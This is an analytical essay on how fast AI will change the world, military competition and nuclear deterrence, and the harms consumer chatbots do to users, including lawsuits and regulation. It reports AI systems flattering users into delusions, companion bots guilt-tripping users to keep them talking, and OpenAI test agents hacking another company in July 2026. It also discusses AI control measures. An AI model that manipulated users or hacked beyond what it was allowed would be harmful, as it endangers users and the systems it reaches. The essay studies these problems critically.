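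Narayanan and Kapoor see four stages between a laboratory result and its effect on the world. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, early users try the products, and organisations and laws slowly adapt. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference illustrate these stages in turn with large language models, an AI code editor, individuals who make simple apps with it, and software tailored to each person.

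Decades can pass between the stages. Edison's company opened its first power stations in 1882, but the large gains in output came mostly in the 1920s, after factory owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work.

Speeding up one stage of a project saves little time if the other stages take much longer. Suppose a navy needs 20 years to get from a scientific idea to a working network of undersea sensors, with 5 years for the science and 15 to design, build, test and install the equipment. If AI makes the science ten times faster, that stage takes six months, but the whole project still takes 15.5 years. This is a partial answer to Pruet and colleagues, who imagine a century of undersea science arriving in a decade. AI might also speed up the design and testing, but ships would still have to lay the sensors.

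Adoption is especially slow where mistakes can kill people. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly picking up what doctors already suspected. The economist Batabyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, draws on this case and finds the argument for slow adoption compelling. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the researcher Ajeya Cotra says adoption is also delayed because developers of something like a self-driving car have to wait for it to fail in real conditions before they can learn from the failures, and because few people want to be the test subjects.

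Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the rapid spread of chatbots is consistent with gradual change, because having access to a technology is different from using it much. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

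### Controlling AI without perfecting it

Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety, and say a reader can accept either argument without the other. They think operators can control an AI system even if nobody has managed to give it the right goals, and say that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard. A company can restrict which files and accounts an agent can reach, record what it does, and require a person to approve risky steps.

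They also argue that harm comes from deploying AI rather than developing it, so governments should worry less about the speed of development. Their main remedy is resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harms that nobody predicted. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Restricting AI to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems.

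The incidents of July 2026 count against the claim about deployment, because OpenAI was still testing the AI systems that hacked another company. Sceptics can answer that an agent with a route to the internet is effectively deployed already, and that closing the route is ordinary security work. That seems fair, but OpenAI had the expertise and a strong reason to do that work and still failed, so control may be hard to practise every day even if it is easy to design.

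### What the sceptics wrote in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded more about what AI can do, but not much about how fast it will change the world. In a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and in AI research itself. Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI starting to improve itself. In the main text of their 2025 guide, the two had written that their thesis would survive even self-improvement, and admitted only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. Narayanan still thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work.

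In November the two joined Rishi Bommasani to announce a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to be widely available. They criticise people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle, among whom they count some of the industry's fiercest opponents. They are almost as critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For instance, AI may speed up the discovery of new medicines while clinical trials still take years. They ask whether regulators could make the trials faster too.

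This makes their view less reassuring. If governments can remove the obstacles to adoption, the pace depends partly on policy, and a country that reforms its institutions well could pull ahead of one with equally good models. A defence planner who accepts the argument should therefore watch a rival's procurement rules and training colleges as closely as its data centres.

### Armed forces have to absorb AI

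Richard Danzig applied the same reasoning to armed forces in his remark about a feast and a wired jaw. Another person Pruet and colleagues interviewed said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." The paper recommends letting officers experiment with AI themselves.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives the idea a historical basis in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding argues this was because the Americans trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, who spread machine tools from one industry to the next. He has also argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy. If he is right, a Chinese lead in AI models would be less alarming than it sounds.

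Slow absorption could lower the risk of war. In the earlier example of preventive war, a state attacked when it faced a sudden decline but waited when the decline was gradual. If Ding is right, AI would shift power gradually too. James Fearon's view that nuclear weapons will continue to deter invasion also suggests a lower risk of war.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about military AI, doubts that the competition over it counts as an arms race. His paper *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two states with comparable strength and closely linked defence policies, and abnormally fast growth in military spending. The United States and China arguably meet the first two conditions, but not the spending condition. Scharre later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounted for roughly 1%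 of the US defence budget, and that the real contest was over whose organisational culture could adopt it.

The budget figure understates what a government could use, however, because private companies own most of the chips and might have to lend them in a crisis. Armies also adopt technology faster in war, so peacetime habits are a poor guide to what a frightened government would do. Ukraine and Russia went from modest numbers of cheap drones in 2022 to millions within about three years, because soldiers who feared losing had less reason to wait for a perfect product.

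Being first may still bring an advantage. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), by Michael Horowitz, ties the length of that advantage to how easily armed forces can adapt commercial AI. If they can do so easily, AI will spread quickly and the inventor's advantage will be brief. If military uses turn out to be much harder to develop from commercial products, the United States and China could keep an advantage for longer, and a country that failed to adapt would lose more.

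### Resilience as a source of advantage

Jackson's (2026) RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to catch an error. Companies are now putting unpredictable agents into such systems. Jackson therefore expects a steady run of AI accidents, most far short of a national catastrophe but together expensive enough to reduce the benefits.

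Jackson borrows from Ding the idea of a sprint to build advanced AI, followed by a marathon to profit from it. Success in the marathon depends on the benefit left after subtracting the damage. Take two imaginary countries that each gain 100 a year from advanced AI. Country A gets it first but loses 40 a year to accidents and misuse, which leaves 60. Country B starts two years later, prepares better and loses only 20, which leaves 80. B catches up eight years after A started, when each has a net gain of 480, and is ahead from then on.

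The result depends on A being unable to use its two-year lead to hold B back, and people who expect a decisive advantage would dispute that. Jackson limits the argument to futures between radical abundance and disaster. Within that range, the argument gives a government that cares only about winning a reason to spend money on safety, and it doesn't require agreement about superintelligence.

A survey by the consultancy Deloitte that Jackson cites found that, among companies already using AI in 2026, almost a quarter made at least moderate use of agents, while only one in five had a mature system for governing them. Most firms were still cautious and slow to adopt agents, as sceptics expect, but some had evidently gone ahead without such a system, which is a reason for concern.

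### Could AI make relations between states more stable?

Many crises begin with a mistake about what the other side intends. In November 1983, some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a nuclear attack. An AI system that compared the exercise with earlier ones and looked for signs of war preparations within NATO countries might have calmed them. But they would have had to trust the system first, and officials who expect an attack may distrust reassuring analysis from a machine.

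Sarah Kreps describes this kind of benefit in the collection from Perry World House and RAND. She sees AGI as "cognitive infrastructure" as well as a weapon, and thinks it could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. These benefits are part of her case for speeding up AGI, along with a shorter period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed is itself the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security. The two agree more than it seems, since Kreps also wants the race to be more transparent. But rivals in a hurry have little reason to be open with each other, so she may not be able to get both speed and transparency.

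AI could also help governments check compliance with treaties on other weapons, by searching satellite images and shipping records for signs of a hidden missile factory. Treaties on AI itself are harder, because inspections would expose too many secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

One proposal is to make military AI recognisable instead of trying to limit all AI. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on marks that inspectors could verify, such as watermarks or distinct hardware for military systems. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from lucrative markets. But a civilian model can do military work without any change to its weights, so inspectors could infer little about an owner's intentions from an unmarked system. The scheme might still be useful for weapons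 and command systems, whose hardware is easier to inspect.

### Criticism of the race narrative

Karl Mueller, in the same collection, shares Mitre's worry that mistaken beliefs about AI could cause instability. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right about the technology, a government that disbelieves them could still start a war. This risk makes it politically important that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found the story of an AI race with China to be largely an American creation.

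Pascal and Hwang (2019) warned that if Americans saw AI as an arms race, they would be more reluctant to share data and software, and joint work on disaster response, climate change and pandemic prevention would suffer. This loss is hard to measure because it consists of projects that nobody started. Criticism of the arms-race view no longer comes only from sceptics. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel (2026) hosted in November, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed with the more cautious forecaster Ege Erdil that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence may require a global treaty.

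Responding to Trump's speech at the United Nations, Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that utopian hype and panic about rogue machine minds rely on the same flawed metaphors. Sinha says both misdirect public concern and get in the way of sensible law. Some critics also argue that the harms of chatbots deserve more of that concern.

A more specific charge is that such talk lets AI companies decide what counts as safe. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), AI technologists have invoked speculative "existential" risks while replacing established safety methods with vague ones, which lowers the standard for military use. Under the older approach, used in civil aviation, an airliner's maker must show that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can yet make such a calculation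 for a language model that advises a commander.

Talk of an AI race suits companies that want light regulation, and it helped delay Trump's order on AI oversight. The charge of self-interest is less convincing against people who warn of catastrophe. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence want something that would ruin the leading laboratories' plans, and researchers who resign in protest give up good salaries. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it.

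If fear of China leads officials to lower their standards, armed forces may adopt unreliable AI faster than hospitals do. This possibility is in tension with the idea that adoption is slow in risky settings. Slow adoption depends partly on rules, and a race with China would put pressure on officials to relax them.

### The pace of 2026

AI advanced faster in 2026 than most gradualists expected. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought since 1859, followed in November, again with the help of AI. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

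The sceptics' guide told readers not to change their minds over a new breakthrough, because the thesis is about AI's impact rather than its ability. That is consistent, but the sceptics also made predictions about ability, some of which now look weak. In 2025 they said that AI researchers were nowhere close to self-improving systems and that AI would far surpass humans at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. It is now hard to exclude mathematics from those tasks, and AI does a growing share of AI research.

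Kapoor and colleagues answer that AI does much better on work a computer can check, such as proofs and programs, than on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence that agents could not yet replace a research team, though a laboratory doesn't need publishable papers from its agents if the agents can run thousands of experiments with measurable results.

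Narayanan and Kapoor's most testable prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that skilled forecasters already come close to the limit of what anyone can know. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, counts this prediction and a similar one about persuasion as failing. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, in September 2026. But Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points a question. The gap was about as small in the spring, and had been 20 points a year before that.

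AI caught up very quickly, then did not pull ahead for two rounds. This is consistent with forecasting having a ceiling near the level of the best humans, though two rounds are too few to be sure. A ceiling would also limit the benefit Kreps hopes for, since AI could give every government a good forecaster but not one much better than the best people.

Even if AI proves the Riemann hypothesis, armed forces will have to train sailors, rewrite procurement contracts and lay cables on the seabed, so the prediction of slow military adoption still stands. It is strongest for submarines, factories and whole armies, where many slow steps separate a discovery from its use. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker can use a newly found flaw the same day without anyone's permission. Slow adoption by defenders adds to the danger, since a hospital or ministry may take months to update its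 software.

Erdil, a gradualist, doesn't expect AI to automate all work until about 2040, but he told Patel there was around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Governments plan for many military dangers less likely than one in five, so even those who share Erdil's view have reason to prepare for a sudden change.

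## The view that the harms of consumer chatbots should come first

Some critics think governments should deal first with the harm that AI products already do to the people who use them. They believe this harm can be measured and addressed through ordinary law, and they object when politicians spend their time on a superintelligence that nobody has built. Many suspect that AI companies prefer politicians to focus on superintelligence.

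### How a chatbot can harm its user

Developers train models to recognise when a user talks about suicide and to suggest a crisis line. The training works best when the user states the danger plainly and early. In a long conversation, the next reply depends on hundreds of earlier messages as well as the training, and the model may continue in the tone of those messages. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges.

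Flattery has a different origin. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too agreeable. Flattery is more dangerous for some users than for others. Suppose a man suspects that his neighbours are spying on him. A friend would probably change the subject or call a doctor, but a chatbot might reply that his suspicion sounds plausible. If he then mentions a van parked outside, the model, which takes the whole conversation as its input, might add the van to the story.

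Companion bots are chatbots that play a friend or partner. Users can talk to them at any hour without giving anything in return, and the bots' makers often earn more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. In more than a third, the bot tried to keep the user talking, for instance by making them feel guilty. Young people may find such tactics especially hard to resist. In *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms* (2026), Weiner warns that emotionally engaging designs could manipulate them.

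Chatbots make false statements because language models produce likely text, which can be wrong. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests make this worse. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly therefore averages 0.2 points if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know." If tests deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would average −0.6 points, and "I don't know" would score higher.

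Such errors can be deadly in medicine. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

People also tell chatbots secrets they would hesitate to put in an email. In 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Two years later, OpenAI removed a sharing option after private conversations turned up in Google searches.

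Finally, models pick up prejudices from their training text. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models statements with the same meaning in standard American English and in African American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and more often suggested convicting them of a crime. Only the dialect differed, so it must have caused the different answers. This is unusually strong evidence of a chatbot harm, although it doesn't show how often employers or courts rely on such answers.

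### Users in distress

The largest figures on distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the number with possible suicidal planning or intent at 1.2 million and the number with possible psychosis or mania at 560,000. Some people belong to more than one group.

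Rare conditions are hard to count. If 1,500 of a million users are planning suicide, a detector that finds 90% of them will flag 1,350 people correctly. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, it will flag about 1,000 people by mistake, and more than 40% of its flags will be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates may change materially.

Even an exact count of distressed users would not show that ChatGPT caused their distress. In a US government survey for 2023, about 5% of adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them. OpenAI has not published the more important number, which is how many of these users got better or worse because of ChatGPT's replies.

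OpenAI did publish figures on the replies themselves. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%. These large improvements suggest that engineers can reduce some of the harm fairly quickly. But OpenAI wrote both the standards and the tests, and the outside clinicians it asked to judge replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

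### What studies of companionship have found

Experiments separate cause from correlation better than usage figures do. In a 2025 trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people.

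However, participants chose how long to talk, so this finding is a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether using one was worse than not using one.

De Freitas and other colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to a companion bot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, and that the benefit recurred over a week of daily use. This is compatible with the fear of dependence, because people can easily come to rely on something that brings relief every day. Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens over years, and both recruited adults, though most of the public alarm is about teenagers.

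### The lawsuits

The best-known case began in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI had technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

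OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's reply that the boy had shown serious risk factors for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a product can still harm a vulnerable person, and under California law the question is usually whether a defect was a substantial factor in the death. The repeated suggestions to seek help support OpenAI's defence, but they also indicate that the software could recognise the danger and that the conversation continued anyway.

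In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines' (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). The motion that led to this described eight of the suits. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

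In April, a federal judge let another suit proceed. It alleges that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and then himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. In January, Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed to settle several families' claims, including one by the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. None of these rulings and settlements decided whether a chatbot caused a death.

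State governments have since turned to lawsuits instead. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, announced separate suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge in the eight suits is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states' examples include encouraging delusions and giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also accuse the company of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

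This approach could avoid much of the difficulty of proving cause. A state that sues over deceptive claims usually has to show that the company misled consumers, which is easier than showing why a particular person died. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks Florida's case probably offers a "plaintiff's playbook" whether or not the state wins.

### Laws and regulators

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's parent company, to explain how they test companion bots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. The commission issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they were not accusations of lawbreaking.

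California went further with Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires operators of companion bots to say that the bot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A reminder that the bot is artificial is easy to provide and enforce, but someone deeply attached to a companion already knows that it is software.

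Other states followed with their own proposals, and by August 2026 legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). Ambrose sees a risk of moral panic and thinks age checks and blanket bans would repeat the mistakes of social media laws. She favors transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a legal duty of care, which would oblige companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. In *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), the group prefers legal duties to voluntary commitments.

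McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that companies are lobbying to have some of their key products exempted. Exemptions matter because people also form attachments to general assistants that are not sold as companions.

### The argument from present harm

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google, is one of the most prominent people to argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harms of consumer chatbots. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) summarises her view that technology leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to regulate themselves so that they can avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

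This argument predates the current wave of concern. In 2023 Alex Hanna and Emily Bender urged readers of *Scientific American* to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype", and a *Nature* editorial asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. Richard Seymour similarly argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. Nicholas Grossman writes in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (2026) that AI's problems are multiplying but that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all".

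Branko Marcetic links hype to harm more directly in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), arguing that people who believe exaggerated claims about AI are more likely to use it in hospitals and wars before it is ready, and to accept its mistakes. This seems plausible, although it applies to any exaggeration of AI's abilities, not only to warnings of extinction.

Gebru's suspicion has some support. Company leaders signed the voluntary White House accord after weeks of public alarm about superintelligence. But the law Amodei wants would let the government block risky training, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to avoid oversight. Gebru's explanation is also hard to test, because it fits opposite decisions. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said that companies had stepped up the rhetoric before selling shares to the public and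 were now using it as an excuse not to sell them.

The case for putting chatbot harms first doesn't depend on anyone's motives, though. A state can order a company to change its product this year and see whether complaints fall, and a court can compensate a family, both without a theory of superintelligence. Ordinary law has also worked against large technology companies before. In August 2026, state attorneys general reached a major settlement with Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

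Present harms, however, extend beyond those of chatbots. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract from immediate issues, which included cyberattacks and terrorist content. Criminals and states already use AI in cyberattacks, so a government that put present harms first would still have to deal with part of the security problem.

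### Rare and irreversible events

The philosopher Huw Price replied to the *Nature* editorial with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather would damage its seals. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk equal to commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

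The reply is stronger because extinction is irreversible. A user's death is final for the family, but the company and its regulators can learn from it and protect other users. Nobody could learn from an extinction, so a policy of waiting for measurable harm would fail in the one case where it could not be corrected.

The rule is harder to apply to a budget. If a chatbot safety programme would certainly save 10 lives, a programme to prevent extinction would save as many on average by reducing the chance of losing 8 billion people by one in 800 million. No one could detect such a small change, so a government that funds only what it can measure would always choose the chatbot programme. If it instead accepted every such estimate, it could be persuaded to fund almost anything.

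Price answers this last objection by saying that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Joseph Carlsmith's first estimate, for example, was about 5%. Critics such as Gebru would dispute the estimates, but to justify ignoring the risk completely, they would have to be almost certain that it was negligible. Such certainty is hard to defend when experts disagree. Price concludes that governments should work on both kinds of risk, and that rules for AI will have to cover both anyway.

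Some people on the political left have reached a similar conclusion. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of The Nation to be afraid and "regulate aggressively", while Jacobin was describing talk of extinction as a sales pitch.

### Do the two concerns compete for attention?

The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm can be at least partly tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines.

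The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than a catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction, but the result was borderline after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such effect.

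This is good evidence that people can worry about two things at once. But reading five headlines is very different from following months of news coverage, and institutions have limited time. A parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on companion bots. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, political agendas and regulators' attention.

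Critics often say that talk of existential risk drives investment in AI and so draws attention away from its harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks for the causal steps missing from this argument. ChatGPT's success may instead have attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed may have caused the fear. Companies also have their own reasons to resist rules on present harms. Google, for example, could seek exemptions from chatbot laws without mentioning extinction.

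Experts also worry about both kinds of risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 risks and each picked the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at only 26.8%, with disinformation close behind at 22.1%. Overreliance and unsafe use, the category nearest to the worries about companion bots, ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity among the experts who rated it. The severity ratings give little support for putting chatbot harms first, though a problem can also deserve priority because it is easier to solve.

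The autumn of 2026 was a small test of whether institutions can handle both concerns. Public alarm about extinction rose sharply in September, and the eight states sued OpenAI over consumer harms in October. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states also raised concerns about rogue agents that commit computer crimes, citing OpenAI's admissions about an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. In this case, at least, lawyers used consumer law to pursue a danger that security analysts also fear.

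## Whether AI could give one state a sudden and decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race to superintelligence, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to sabotage any country that tries. Both proposals assume that AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals, for example by destroying their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but they could still respond to an invasion with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also take away their ability to respond with nuclear weapons.

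A strategic monopoly requires four steps:

1. AI makes scientific research much faster.
2. The research produces a military breakthrough.
3. The leading country builds and deploys the breakthrough before its rivals can respond.
4. The breakthrough prevents them from retaliating with nuclear weapons.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a state leading in AI could dominate most of the world without overcoming nuclear deterrence, unless nuclear-armed allies defended its victims.

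### From faster research to a military breakthrough

More than half of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues cite this result and quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, who think a century's worth of progress in a decade "seems likely" if companies keep scaling up AI with no agreement to slow down. Most of the people making these forecasts are not experts on sensors or submarines.

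The evidence is firmer for fields in which a computer can check the answer. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the past decade that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, will solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough computing power and data. The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit that pattern, but undersea sensing fits it only partly. A navy can easily score a program that picks a submarine's signal out of recorded noise, but it probably has few recordings of its rivals' quietest submarines with which to train the program.

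The submarine example from Pruet and colleagues shows how much could change if the acceleration did reach undersea sensing. At ten times the old pace, the decade from 2030 would bring 100 years of progress, so navies in 2040 would face sensors they had not expected until 2130. The science in 2040 would already be fifty years ahead of what planners expect by the time the United States retires its Columbia-class submarines.

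Getting a century of progress in a decade depends on AI making every part of the research ten times faster. Suppose half of the research time goes to sea trials that AI can't shorten. A year's work would then take 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 years, and the decade would bring about 18 years of progress instead of 100. That would still be uncomfortable for a navy whose fleet takes decades to replace, but much less of a shock.

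One possible breakthrough is better magnetic detection of submarines. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and detectors made with superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, can be extremely sensitive to such disturbances. Today's superconductors need intense cooling, which is awkward at sea. AI is beginning to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, although Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough when they wrote in February 2026.

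Even a very good magnetic detector would have a short range. The magnetic disturbance from a hull shrinks with roughly the cube of the distance, so a detector a thousand times as sensitive can find a submarine only ten times as far away. To search an ocean, a navy would need a great many detectors on drones or buoys. Building and deploying them would take years, as sceptics of rapid change would expect, and rivals would probably notice.

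### Finding every submarine

Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea and a rival searches for each one independently. If each search succeeds half the time, the rival has about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of finding all four. If each succeeds nine times in ten, the chance is about 66% (0.9⁴). Less than doubling the chance of finding each submarine therefore makes finding all four more than ten times as likely.

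The rival must also sink them at almost the same moment, before any captain learns that a war has begun. If it sinks nine in ten of the submarines it finds, its chance of destroying all four falls from 66% to 43%. One surviving submarine may carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities.

The searches would probably not be independent, though. A new kind of sensor is likely to work against all four submarines or against none. Suppose a magnetic detector has an even chance of working in deep water, and finds every submarine if it works. The chance of finding any particular submarine is still 50%, but the chance of finding all four is also 50%, instead of 6%. This dependence can also help the defender, because one good method of masking a hull's magnetism could hide the whole fleet again.

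Some countries have smaller nuclear forces. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine on patrol and has no nuclear missiles on land, so a rival would need to find only that submarine.

### Fearon's case that deterrence would survive

James Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to let any country escape nuclear retaliation. In his chapter of the 2025 collection from Perry World House and RAND, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and 7% of the United States', yet neither country could safely invade it. An AI-driven economic boom would not change this. To invade safely, an attacker would have to destroy North Korea's weapons before North Korea could use them or intercept nearly all of them in flight.

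**Mobile launchers.** Many nuclear missiles travel on trucks, which can hide in forests and tunnels. AI might find them by combining satellite images with radio signals and other data. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker's chance of destroying each is independent of the others:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Launchers left on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
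| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
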